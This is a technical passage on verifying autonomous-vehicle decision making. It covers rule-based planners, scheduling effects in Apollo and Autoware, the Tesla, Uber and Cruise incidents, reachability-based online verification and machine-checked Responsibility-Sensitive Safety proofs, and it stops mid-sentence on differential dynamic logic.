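*Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) compares learned and programmed decision logic. Learned logic generalises across varied scenes, but its safety is hard to ensure because it is hard for people to interpret. Programmed logic takes extensive human effort, but engineers can inspect it and trace an action back to its cause. However, complex traffic requires so many rules and transitions that even hand-written logic can become impossible to follow.

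### Plans and behaviour blocks

The decision function of a small rule-based agent can come close to being explicit in all five senses. *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presents such an agent for a simulated taxi on a square grid. The agent stores "beliefs", the facts it currently takes to be true, and chooses among plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard (the beliefs that must hold before the plan applies) and a body (the actions to take). The emergency plans fit in a small table.

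| What the agent believes | Human believed ready | Human not believed ready |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable obstacle | Keep autonomous control | Keep autonomous control |
| Harsh environment, such as ice | Hand over control | Sound alarm, slow down, keep control |
| Unavoidable obstacle | Hand over control | Sound alarm, brake |

The team also wrote four properties in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One property is that the agent brakes whenever it believes there is an unavoidable obstacle and does not believe the human is ready. A program called a model checker can then search every possible run of the agent's code for a violation.

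The plans and properties are short enough for a reader to check some of this by eye. If the agent believes both that an obstacle is unavoidable and that the environment is harsh, the order of the plans gives priority to the obstacle, so with no human ready the agent brakes. But another of the four properties requires the separate "slow down" action whenever the environment is harsh and no human is ready, so, read literally, it fails in this case. The conflict is harmless because braking also slows the car. A reader can find it in a few minutes, but would have no realistic chance of finding it by reading a list of weights.

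A more serious limit is that the properties are about the agent's beliefs. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the agent has no belief about it, so it satisfies the braking property even if it hits the obstacle.

Real driving needs many more manoeuvres than this. Many earlier vehicles used finite state machines, in which an engineer lists every driving mode and every switch between modes. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer, 2020) argues that these become hard to explain, maintain and extend when there are many modes. It instead divides driving into behaviour blocks. Each block has an invocation condition that determines whether the behaviour can start, a commitment condition that determines whether it can continue, and a command that is its output.

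For a lane change, the invocation condition is that an adjacent lane is reachable and has large enough gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind. The commitment condition stays true until the whole car is in the new lane, or back in the old one if the gap closes and the car aborts. The command is a corridor for a trajectory planner to follow.

Simple components called arbitrators choose among the blocks that apply. An arbitrator may take the option with the highest priority, follow a fixed sequence, choose at random or pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Orzechowski's team advises using costs rarely, because a cost that mixes many aims makes the choice hard to understand. They expect arbitrators to be simple enough for formal verification, but they demonstrated the design only in simulation, without a proof.

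Because the two conditions differ, the planner's memory of whether a manoeuvre is under way can mislead a tester: the same position can lead to different decisions that both follow from the written rules. Suppose a car is halfway through a lane change when the gap shrinks slightly below the minimum for starting one. The running planner may still be committed to finishing. If the tester starts a fresh run from that position with no manoeuvre under way, the invocation condition fails and the car does not start the lane change.

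Bouchard's planner, which uses readable rules, drove a University of Waterloo test car for more than 110 kilometres in urban traffic on public roads. Safety drivers intervened 58 times, or about once every 1.9 kilometres. Bouchard attributes every intervention to noisy perception or the short range of the lidar, and none to the planner. This is the developer's own attribution. The readable rules did not make the car as a whole reliable, but they at least made it possible to ask whether the planner had responded correctly to its inputs.

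### Open code, variable behaviour

Apollo and Autoware publish their code, but in 2024 Li and colleagues found that the same scene could still lead to different runs. The cause is scheduling, the order in which the computer runs an autopilot's modules. The modules exchange messages through communication software, and the time each one takes to finish varies.

Suppose the planner replaces "go" with "brake". If the controller runs just before the new plan arrives, it uses the old plan, and the car keeps accelerating until the next cycle instead of braking in the current one. With cycles of a tenth of a second, a car at 20 m/s travels another two metres before it starts to brake. In a test at the limit of what the car can handle, that can turn a near miss into a collision.

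Autoware allows this because it does not strictly enforce the flow of data from planning to control. In Apollo, the variation comes from an optional multithreading mode, in which the result depends on how fast the modules run. If $\omega_t$ is the order and timing of the modules in a given cycle, the decision is $u_t = \pi(z_t, m_t, \omega_t)$. The published modules fix the possible results, but the processor's workload helps determine which one occurs. A mathematical definition of the autopilot therefore has to include the scheduler as well as the planning rules.

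The team made Autoware's results reproducible by running its modules in a fixed order. They point out that this order produces only one of the original system's possible behaviours. A car with the standard scheduler could get different pass or fail results.

### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's driving software once contained a rule that let a car roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla listed the conditions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The owner had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s). The system had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction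 needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car went through at up to 5.6 mph if all seven conditions held, and stopped otherwise.

A regulator can object to such a rule without waiting for a crash. Tesla knew of no collision or injury connected with the feature, but US traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, and the rule plainly allowed the car to proceed without one. NHTSA met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022. The next day Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars through a software update that switched the feature off.

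The rule had been in use for fifteen months before the first meeting in Tesla's chronology, so having it in writing did not lead to an early objection. The description is also readable but inexact, because nobody could calculate the car's decision from it without knowing what counted as "relevant" or as sufficient visibility.

Removing the rule did not end complaints about the behaviour. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with its Full Self-Driving Beta software, and Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA's examples of unsafe conduct at intersections again included failing to come to a complete stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the agency had raised concerns about how the software operated in four road environments, and Tesla proposed improvements in response. Switching off a rule removes one cause of a behaviour, but other parts of the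 software may still produce it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules that determined what the software did with this information.

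When the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an object of unknown type as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Over the next few seconds the software classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching several times between the first two. Each change discarded the earlier positions that showed her moving sideways. The predictions alternated between a stationary object and one travelling along the next lane, and neither placed her in the car's path.

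Other rules governed emergencies, which Uber defined as situations requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. If permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking fully just to soften the impact.

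The limits on braking and jerk are enough to calculate whether the car could have stopped. Within them, stopping from 45 mph takes about 43 metres. The car was roughly 110 metres from the point of impact when the radar detected the woman, and about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It could have stopped from either point. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres away. It struck her at 39 mph.

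Most of these rules are easy to understand individually, and the delay had a stated reason. They were dangerous together because the prediction rules used up the time for ordinary braking, and the emergency rules then ruled out hard braking, the remaining option. A specification might have exposed this in advance. For example, it could have required the software to always predict the path of an object that has been crossing the road steadily for several seconds. A model that allowed the object's classification to change would have failed that check.

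In its final report, the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risks of its system's limitations. It also found that the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. Uber had relied on her to handle situations that its rules did not. The written rules and recorded data later let investigators reconstruct the failure step by step, and Uber changed its path prediction and emergency braking.

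### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall report to NHTSA that November, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed where it was.

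Pulling over is often a sensible response to a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here the software pulled over in a situation where that response did not apply. A model checker working with beliefs, as in the taxi agent, could have correctly proved that the car always pulls over when it believes a side impact has occurred. To prevent the dragging, engineers would have needed either a guarantee about how the software classified collisions or a rule that remained safe when the classification was wrong. Such a rule might keep the car still whenever it has lost track of a pedestrian who was close by a moment earlier. To write one, engineers would need to know which mistakes perception is likely to make, and they would have to learn this by testing the sensors and perception software.

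## Predicting the vehicle's behaviour from the two functions

The autopilot, the assessor and other people on the road all need to predict an autonomous vehicle's behaviour, but each has different information.

An autopilot has to forecast its own vehicle's behaviour. Before it pulls out, it must estimate how long the car will take to clear the road and how much room it will then need to stop. This requires its own actuation functions, the scene as its sensors report it, and some limit on what other vehicles may do. The autopilot needs no description of its own decision function because it can run that function. Li and colleagues called this forecast virtually impossible without explicit definitions.

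An assessor, such as a tester or regulator, predicts the vehicle's behaviour from outside, with more time than the vehicle has and, in a simulator, with the true position of every object. The actuation functions are enough to show that a crash was avoidable. To predict what the vehicle will do, the assessor also needs the decision function, including its memory and scheduling, and a model of perception errors.

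Other road users also predict what the car will do, but without access to either function. The van driver sees a car approaching the yield sign and guesses, from experience of other cars, whether it will stop. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, argue that the behaviour of autonomous systems must appear safe as well as be safe, because these systems will move among people who neither use nor operate them.

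### Conditions for stopping and for going

A few inequalities determine what is possible, for both the autopilot and the assessor. Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v_e$ and is at distance $x_e$ from a conflict zone, the stretch of road where its path overlaps another vehicle's. The zone covers a length $cd$ of the car's path. A vehicle on the main road is at distance $x_a$ from the zone, and the next vehicle ahead of the car is $x_f$ beyond the zone. Li and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the arriving vehicle drives at the speed limit $vl$ throughout and the vehicle ahead is stationary.

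The car can wait if it can stop before the zone:

$$B(v_e) \le x_e.$$

To cross instead, it must travel $x_e + cd$ to get clear, which takes $AT(v_e, x_e+cd)$ seconds at full acceleration. The arriving vehicle must not reach the zone in that time, and the car must then be able to stop behind the vehicle ahead:

$$vl\cdot AT(v_e,\,x_e+cd) \le x_a, \qquad B\big(AV(v_e,\,x_e+cd)\big) \le x_f.$$

In a merge, the zone shrinks to a point, so $cd = 0$. But the car stays in the arriving vehicle's lane, and that vehicle needs room to brake behind it:

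$$vl\cdot AT(v_e,\,x_e) + B(vl) \le x_a, \qquad B\big(AV(v_e,\,x_e)\big) \le x_f.$$

Under these conditions, a car running Apollo should wait for the van before merging. At 5 m/s and 20 metres from the main road, the car needs 6.1 metres to stop, so it can wait. Going would take 2.9 seconds, during which the van covers 64 metres at 80 km/h. If the van brakes as Apollo does, it needs another 59.5 metres to stop. For the car to go safely, the van would therefore have to be at least about 124 metres away, but it is only 60 metres away.

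### A yield sign at 10 metres per second

Suppose Apollo is travelling at 10 m/s towards a crossroads with a yield sign. It is 17.3 metres from a conflict zone 24 metres long, and the speed limit on the main road is 80 km/h. Apollo's stopping distance from 10 m/s is also 17.3 metres, so this is the last point at which the car can stop before the zone.

The vehicle must travel 41.3 metres to clear the zone. Apollo's table gives 3.2 seconds and a final speed of 15.0 m/s for 40 metres, and 3.9 seconds and 16.2 m/s for 50 metres. Interpolating between them gives about 3.3 seconds and 15.2 m/s. A car on the main road at 80 km/h covers about 73 metres in that time, so it must be at least that far away. Apollo needs about 32 metres to stop from 15.2 m/s, so that much road must be clear beyond the junction. Li and colleagues calculate 73.9 and 32.2 metres. The first figure differs slightly because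 of rounding, since a car at 80 km/h travels 2.2 metres in a tenth of a second. The speed limit matters more than the rounding, because a driver doing 100 km/h would cover 91 metres before the junction was clear.

An autopilot that assumed constant braking at 6 m/s² would calculate its stopping distance as $15.2^2/12$, or about 19 metres. With a stationary car 20 metres beyond the junction, it would decide to go. If it then braked with Apollo's gradual build-up, it would still be travelling at about 11 m/s (40 km/h) when it hit that car. It might detect the error part-way across and brake sooner, but it could then stop inside the junction, as Apollo often did when Li and colleagues simulated its approach to a yield sign. The constant-braking formula is mathematically explicit but doesn't describe how this vehicle brakes, so definitions must be accurate as well as explicit.

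The pair of 73.9 and 32.2 metres is also only one of many safe combinations, because it assumes full acceleration. If Apollo held its speed at 10 m/s, it would need 4.1 seconds to clear the junction, so the arriving car would have to be at least 92 metres away, but 17.3 metres of clear road beyond the junction would be enough. Li and colleagues accept that manoeuvres below their critical values can be safe, both for this reason and because the arriving driver may slow down. The conditions are therefore sufficient for a safe crossing to exist, given the assumptions, but not necessary.

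### A traffic light from rest

At a traffic light the signals hold back the cross traffic, so time replaces the arriving vehicle in the conditions. Let yellow last $t_y$ seconds, followed by an all-red phase of $t_{ar}$ seconds before the side road gets its green. A car that decides to go just as the light turns yellow must enter before red and leave before the side road's green:

$$AT(v_e,\,x_e) \le t_y, \qquad AT(v_e,\,x_e+cd) \le t_y + t_{ar}.$$

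It must also have room to stop beyond the junction, as before.

When Li and colleagues simulated such a light, they set yellow to three seconds and all-red to two, and the junction was again 24 metres long. Suppose Apollo is standing at the line when the light turns yellow. Its table gives 5.0 seconds to cover 20 metres from rest and 6.0 seconds to cover 30, so 24 metres takes about 5.4 seconds. When the side road gets its green light after five seconds, the car still has four metres to go. No choice of throttle can change that, so the only lawful option is to stay at the line. Li and colleagues calculate that the Carla and LGSVL autopilots could cross the same junction in time from a standstill.

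### What the car can do and what it will do

None of these conditions includes the decision function, so none is enough to predict what the autopilot will choose. When Li and colleagues started Apollo from rest at the simulated light, it set off in all nine runs, although it could not cross lawfully in any of them. When approaching at 5 m/s, it waited in all ten runs, although it had the time and room to cross in nine. An assessor who had perfect A/D functions and assumed that the autopilot would use them sensibly would have been wrong about almost every run.

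Now suppose the assessor also knows $\pi$, whose rule at the yield sign is "go if both conditions hold, otherwise stop". If 40 metres are clear beyond the junction, the assessor can predict before any test that the car will go when the arriving vehicle is 80 metres away and wait when it is 70 metres away. If perception can misjudge that distance by three metres either way, the prediction is uncertain from about 71 to 77 metres. Outside that range, it holds for every distance, including untested ones.

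### Computing every position the car might reach

The worked examples treat $B$, $AT$ and $AV$ as exact, but on a real road each varies within a range. If a car takes anywhere from 3.0 to 3.6 seconds to clear the junction, the arriving vehicle must be 80 metres away instead of 73. No single simulated car can represent the worst case, because weak acceleration gives the longest crossing time, while strong acceleration gives the highest exit speed and therefore the longest stopping distance.

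Reachability analysis deals with this by calculating a reachable set for the whole car, like the one for the brake model. In *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Althoff and Dolan point out that a plan that is safe when the car follows it perfectly may still end in a collision if the car deviates from it.

The calculation proceeds in short intervals of time:

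1. Start with every state that is consistent with the sensor readings, for example all positions within 20 centimetres of the measured one.
2. Use the equations of motion to find a set that encloses every state the car could reach in the next interval, whatever the disturbances do within their limits.
3. Repeat from that larger set until the end of the plan.
4. Add the length and width of the car to get the area of road it might occupy, and work out the corresponding area for every other road user.

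If $\mathcal{R}_e(t)$ is the reachable set of the car at time $t$, $\mathrm{occ}$ converts states into occupied road, and $\mathcal{O}_b(t)$ is the area that road user $b$ might occupy, the plan avoids collision if

$$\mathrm{occ}\big(\mathcal{R}_e(t)\big) \cap \mathcal{O}_b(t) = \varnothing$$

for every $b$ and every $t$.

Ordinary simulation cannot replace reachability analysis. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, by Althoff and Dolan, uses a vehicle model with seven state variables, which was tested on a Cadillac. Trying only the highest and lowest starting value of each variable takes $2^7 = 128$ runs, and every uncertain input or parameter doubles that number. These runs would still miss disturbances that vary over time, such as gusts of wind that reinforce the car's swaying.

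The sets grow quickly, especially for other road users. Suppose we know only the van's present position, its speed of 22 m/s and that it can speed up or slow down at no more than 5 m/s². After $t$ seconds it could be anywhere in a stretch of road $5t^2$ metres long, which is 5 metres after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three. As long as the van's driver obeys the speed limit, the van cannot reach the far end of this stretch.

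The reachable set for the ego vehicle stays much smaller, because its controller keeps steering it back towards the plan. Althoff and Dolan reject a fixed safety margin around the planned path, though it would be simpler, because no single width suits every manoeuvre. In a hard swerve, a car can stray more than a metre from its path, and the reachable set is wide enough to cover this. The set is narrow when the car creeps between parked cars, where a fixed margin of even less than a metre could keep it out of a gap it fits through easily.

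As with the brake, a proof covers the real car only if the model encloses its behaviour. In a separate paper on vehicle models, Althoff and Dolan show that a simple model can enclose the behaviour of a much more detailed one if engineers add enough disturbance to the simple model, but they checked this only for a finite number of test manoeuvres. The program that computes the sets could also contain mistakes. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, addressed this by proving that a method for predicting other vehicles' positions is correct, using a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a proof. The proof accounts for the computer's rounding of numbers and assumes that sensor readings stay within certain bounds.

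### Verifying each plan on the road

Developers cannot carry out this analysis in advance for every traffic situation, so Althoff and Dolan have the car do it while driving, which they call online verification. The car may follow only plans that have passed the check, and every plan must end with a manoeuvre that stops the car in a safe place. The car follows its old plan while the computer checks a new one, and keeps following it if the new one fails. If the first plan is safe, the car therefore always has a safe plan to follow.

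The guarantee depends on four assumptions. The sensors detect every relevant road user. The models include all relevant behaviour. The bounds on noise and disturbances are wide enough, either always or with a stated probability such as 99.999 per cent. Other road users obey the traffic rules until the car detects a violation, after which the analysis no longer assumes that they follow the rule they broke. Under these assumptions the car is legally safe, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the rules. The car can still be in a collision, for example if another driver hits it from behind while it is standing in a traffic jam.

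Because the sets grow so fast, a check against all lawful behaviour would reject many sensible plans that look several seconds ahead. Pek and Althoff avoid this problem in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Their planner chooses a comfortable course based on what other drivers will most likely do. The verifier then finds the last moment on that course at which an escape is still guaranteed, and attaches an emergency manoeuvre that starts there. The car can follow the comfortable course until that moment, and it has normally verified a new plan by then.

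A BMW 7-series running the verifier remained safe in all 127 driving experiments. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of a car without reacting to it. After seven seconds, the verifier's emergency manoeuvre took over and stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In other experiments, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a software-simulated vehicle that cut in and braked hard, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian whose movement was simulated. Each check took less than 40 milliseconds. The experiments are good evidence that the calculations are fast enough and that a real car can drive the emergency manoeuvres, but they provide little evidence about whether sensors would detect such hazards in time.

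Pek and Althoff also measured how often the system would interfere in ordinary traffic. They recorded a human driving a 17-kilometre route into Munich four times and ran the checks afterwards, treating the driver's current input as the plan. In the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.4 per cent) succeeded, and they examined the other 101 by hand.

| Cause of the failed check | Number |
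|---|---|
| **Situation really unsafe** | **47** |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 |
| **False alarm** | **54** |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 |
| Numerical failure in the optimiser | 14 |
| Vehicle turning into a car park outside the map | 7 |

The drives averaged 23 minutes, so 54 is a fairly high number of false alarms, though the longest unjustified intervention would have lasted only 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Most of the false alarms came from an incomplete description of the traffic rules, and none came from the model of the car's motion.

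These results are most useful to the wider argument about explicit definitions because the verifier never needed a decision function. It used a bounded model of the car and checked one proposed plan at a time, whether the plan came from a normal planner, a malicious one or a human. *SanDRA* (2025) extends the method to a large language model that makes driving decisions. It computes the states the car can reach while carrying out the proposed action and obeying the traffic rules, and keeps an emergency solution ready in parallel. Such a verifier can show that the car will stay safe even if it cannot predict whether the car will wait or go.

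*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) argues that the more accurate kind of reachability analysis is still too slow for real-time use in complex surroundings, and proposes a neural network to speed up the approximate kind. A reachable set that is too large causes false alarms, while one that is too small can miss a possible collision, so the network's error needs a proven limit before its output can support a proof. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, keep the sets large enough by using intervals, which carry a lower and an upper limit for each quantity throughout the calculation. Their method needs no heavy computation in advance. It cut safety violations by over 99 per cent in a racing simulation and drove a model racing car without a crash.

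### When other people respond

Even exact knowledge of both functions is not enough to predict the whole loop, because the surroundings change according to a function $g$ that nobody has written down for human beings. Harel and colleagues list situations that people handle routinely but autonomous vehicles still do not handle well, such as cyclists weaving through traffic and police officers directing it by hand. They add that an autonomous system also changes how the people around it behave. The autopilot's forecast of the van depends on what the van's driver will do, which depends on what the driver expects the car to do.

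This can make a prediction wrong even when software drives every vehicle. In merging tests with Apollo at 15 m/s, Li and colleagues found that the ego vehicle usually merged first when the arriving vehicle started 65 to 80 metres from the merge point, but waited when it started 90 to 150 metres away, even though the larger gap should have been easier to merge into. The arriving vehicle had time to shift sideways within its lane and pass when it started farther away, but had to stop when it started closer, so the ego vehicle went ahead. No one could have predicted this pattern from the two vehicles' A/D functions, because it came from how each vehicle responded to the other.

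Set-based prediction avoids the problem by covering every lawful response, without having to predict which one will occur, but this makes the vehicle cautious. Apollo needs a 124-metre gap to merge, which is 5.6 seconds at 80 km/h, and no such gap appears in a steady stream of cars four seconds apart. Human drivers get in by edging forward and expecting someone to slow down. An autopilot can edge forward too, as long as it can still stop, but the worst-case guarantee no longer applies once it enters the main road relying on another driver to slow down.

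Other road users can also mispredict what the car will do, even when its own calculations are right. One second after Apollo starts braking for the yield sign from 10 m/s, it is still travelling at 8 m/s, 8 metres from the junction. According to its braking function, it will stop in time, but a driver on the main road sees a car one second away from pulling out and may brake hard or swerve. If Apollo braked earlier and more gently, other drivers could tell sooner that it was giving way.

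## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a provable limit on decisions

The verifier in the BMW experiments had to recalculate, for every new plan, where the car and other road users might be. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) gets a similar guarantee from a formula that a car can evaluate with a few multiplications. RSS defines which actions are permitted, and any decision function can then choose among them.

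For a car following another in a single lane, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, write the set as a range of accelerations:

$$A = \begin{cases} [-b_{\max},\ a_{\max}] & \text{if } x \ge d,\\ [-b_{\max},\ -b_{\min}] & \text{if } x < d. \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the gap between the cars and $d$ is the safe distance. While the gap is long enough, the car may do anything from full braking to full acceleration. Once the gap is too short, the car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The limit $-b_{\max}$ matters to the car behind because its safe distance is calculated assuming that the car ahead brakes no harder than that.

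An autopilot that nobody can analyse can still be kept within this range. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the simplex architecture, which has three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives. A decision module compares the gap with $d$ and, when the gap is about to become too short, gives control to a simple baseline controller that brakes. The advanced controller takes over again when the gap is safe. The safety proof concerns only the decision module and the baseline controller, so it holds however complex the network is. If the network follows too closely, the baseline controller will brake repeatedly and make the ride jerky, but the vehicle will not hit the car in front.

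### The safe following distance

Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the safe distance as

$$d = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula has four parameters:

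- $\rho$ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking;
- $a_{\max}$ is the hardest it may accelerate during that time;
- $b_{\min}$ is the least it will brake afterwards;
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest the front car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

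Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 1$ s, $a_{\max} = 2$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 4$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². The front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after 25 metres. The rear car accelerates during the response time, covering 21 metres and reaching 22 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after another 60.5 metres, having travelled 81.5 metres in all. The safe distance is therefore 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

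| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m |
| Rear car holds its speed while responding | 45.0 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Better brakes reduce the required following distance by 20 metres, but the shorter distance is safe only if the car can brake as hard as measured. If the car follows at 56.5 metres but its brakes deliver 3.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 4, in the worst case it will need 8.6 more metres to stop and will hit the stationary front car at about 28 km/h. The proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to this car because the braking assumption would be false.

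The formula also assumes that braking starts at full strength when the response time ends. Apollo takes a second to build up to 4 m/s² and drops below it again in the last two seconds of a stop, so it breaks the rule for $b_{\min} = 4$. It still stops from 20 m/s in 50 metres, the same distance as a car that brakes steadily at 4 m/s². An engineer could account for Apollo's actual braking by replacing the third term with the measured braking function, $B(v_r + \rho\,a_{\max})$. Apollo needs about 58.5 metres to stop from 22 m/s, which gives a safe distance of 54.5 metres. The reasoning still holds because Apollo never brakes harder than the 8 m/s² assumed for the front car.

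### The proof for one lane

A situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than $d$. Let $t_b$ be the moment it becomes dangerous. In the proper response, the rear car may do anything for the first $\rho$ seconds after $t_b$ except accelerate harder than $a_{\max}$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or more for as long as the situation stays dangerous. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must remain stopped.

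The proof first shows that one proper response avoids a collision, then uses induction to extend this to a whole journey.

1. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ from the start, while the rear car accelerates and then brakes less hard. If the two speeds are ever equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. It is positive at the start, and the formula for $d$ keeps the cars from overlapping at the end.
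2. Let $t_1$ be the moment when the rear car first sets off. It has not hit anyone from behind while standing still, and the third part of the proper response means that the gap is safe at $t_1$.
3. Now suppose the car has reached some time $t_i$ without a collision and with a safe gap. If the gap stays safe for ever, there is no collision, because a situation must become dangerous before the cars can touch.
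4. Otherwise there is a first moment $t_b$ when the situation becomes dangerous. The car makes the proper response until a time $t_e$, when either the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By step 1, it hits nothing in between.
5. If the gap is safe at $t_e$, call that moment $t_{i+1}$. If the car has stopped, it waits for a safe gap, and $t_{i+1}$ is the moment it sets off again. Either way it is back in the situation of step 3, so the argument repeats for the rest of the journey.

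This rules out the "butterfly effects" that worried Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. No series of harmless-looking decisions can lead to a rear-end collision that is the car's fault, because the car always has a response available that avoids one. The proof holds however the car makes decisions, as long as it responds properly.

This definition of safe distance covers only collisions with the car in front, and only if that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. Other situations need their own definitions. For example, when two cars approach each other head-on, their stopping distances add up instead of partly cancelling. With the same parameters and both cars travelling at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 163 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side to brake harder in that case.

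### Why the checks combine

In RSS, the rules for a car's several neighbours don't conflict, because each dangerous situation on the lane puts an upper limit on the car's acceleration. If the gap to one car requires braking at 4 m/s² or more and the gap to another allows up to 2 m/s² of acceleration, braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. The autopilot can therefore check each neighbour separately and apply the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these separate checks star-shape calculations, and the inductive proof depends on them because it considers one pair of cars at a time.

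Even a small, reasonable-sounding change to the rules, such as requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, would invalidate this proof technique. The new rule would set a lower limit on acceleration, so a car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would have to brake and accelerate at once. To resolve the conflict, an autopilot would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation. The definitions therefore partly reflect what can be proved, as well as what counts as good driving.

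### Checking the proof by machine

The original proof was a page of ordinary mathematical prose. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its rules in terms of motion and differential equations but does not formalise them logically, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

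Crisafulli and colleagues went further by checking the safety proof by computer, using the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and HOL-CSP, its extension for describing concurrent processes. Each car is a process with a driving strategy that returns a set of accelerations. Another process, named after Maxwell's demon, sets how much time passes before the cars next observe one another. The proof covers every acceleration in the set and every time step shorter than the response time, which is more than any number of simulations could cover.

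They found several mistakes in the original argument. One was the inference that two braking cars cannot collide during an interval if the front car is ahead at both ends of it. Their positions can cross and cross back in between. The original also treated the response time, a property of the car, as if it were the time step used in the analysis. The conclusion turned out to be true anyway, but it needed a stronger statement to carry the induction. Let

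$$d_0 = \left[\frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+,$$

which is the safe distance for a car with no response time. The machine-checked proof shows that the gap always stays longer than $d_0$. In the example $d_0$ is 25 metres, so between 25 and 56.5 metres the car is in a dangerous situation but can still stop in time.

That part of the proof took 700 lines. Extending it from two cars to any number took about 100 more. The team also proved a version that uses the car's actual acceleration in place of $a_{\max}$, which gives the 45 metres in the table for a car holding a steady speed. The rule for sideways distances was the hardest to prove. It needed 64 separate cases because cars can drift both left and right, whereas the main proof has them only going forwards.

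All of this rests on five assumptions that the team states: sensors are perfect, each car gets exactly the acceleration it chooses for the whole time step, no car mistakes one kind of road user for another, everyone follows the same strategy, and everyone stays in lane. The brake tests described earlier contradict the second assumption most directly. The work also does not estimate how often a car will meet a situation outside the model, as is clear from the fuller project report, *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP* (Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, 2021).

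The proof also helps testers, because its cases show where a following car's behaviour changes. The team turned these cases into four classes of test, all with gaps between $d_0$ and $d$. They left out gaps above $d$, where the rule allows any acceleration and there is nothing to check, and gaps below $d_0$, where a collision may be unavoidable.

Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, offers another route. Its formulas describe programs that mix a controller's decisions with the continuous motion of a vehicle. A typical one has the form

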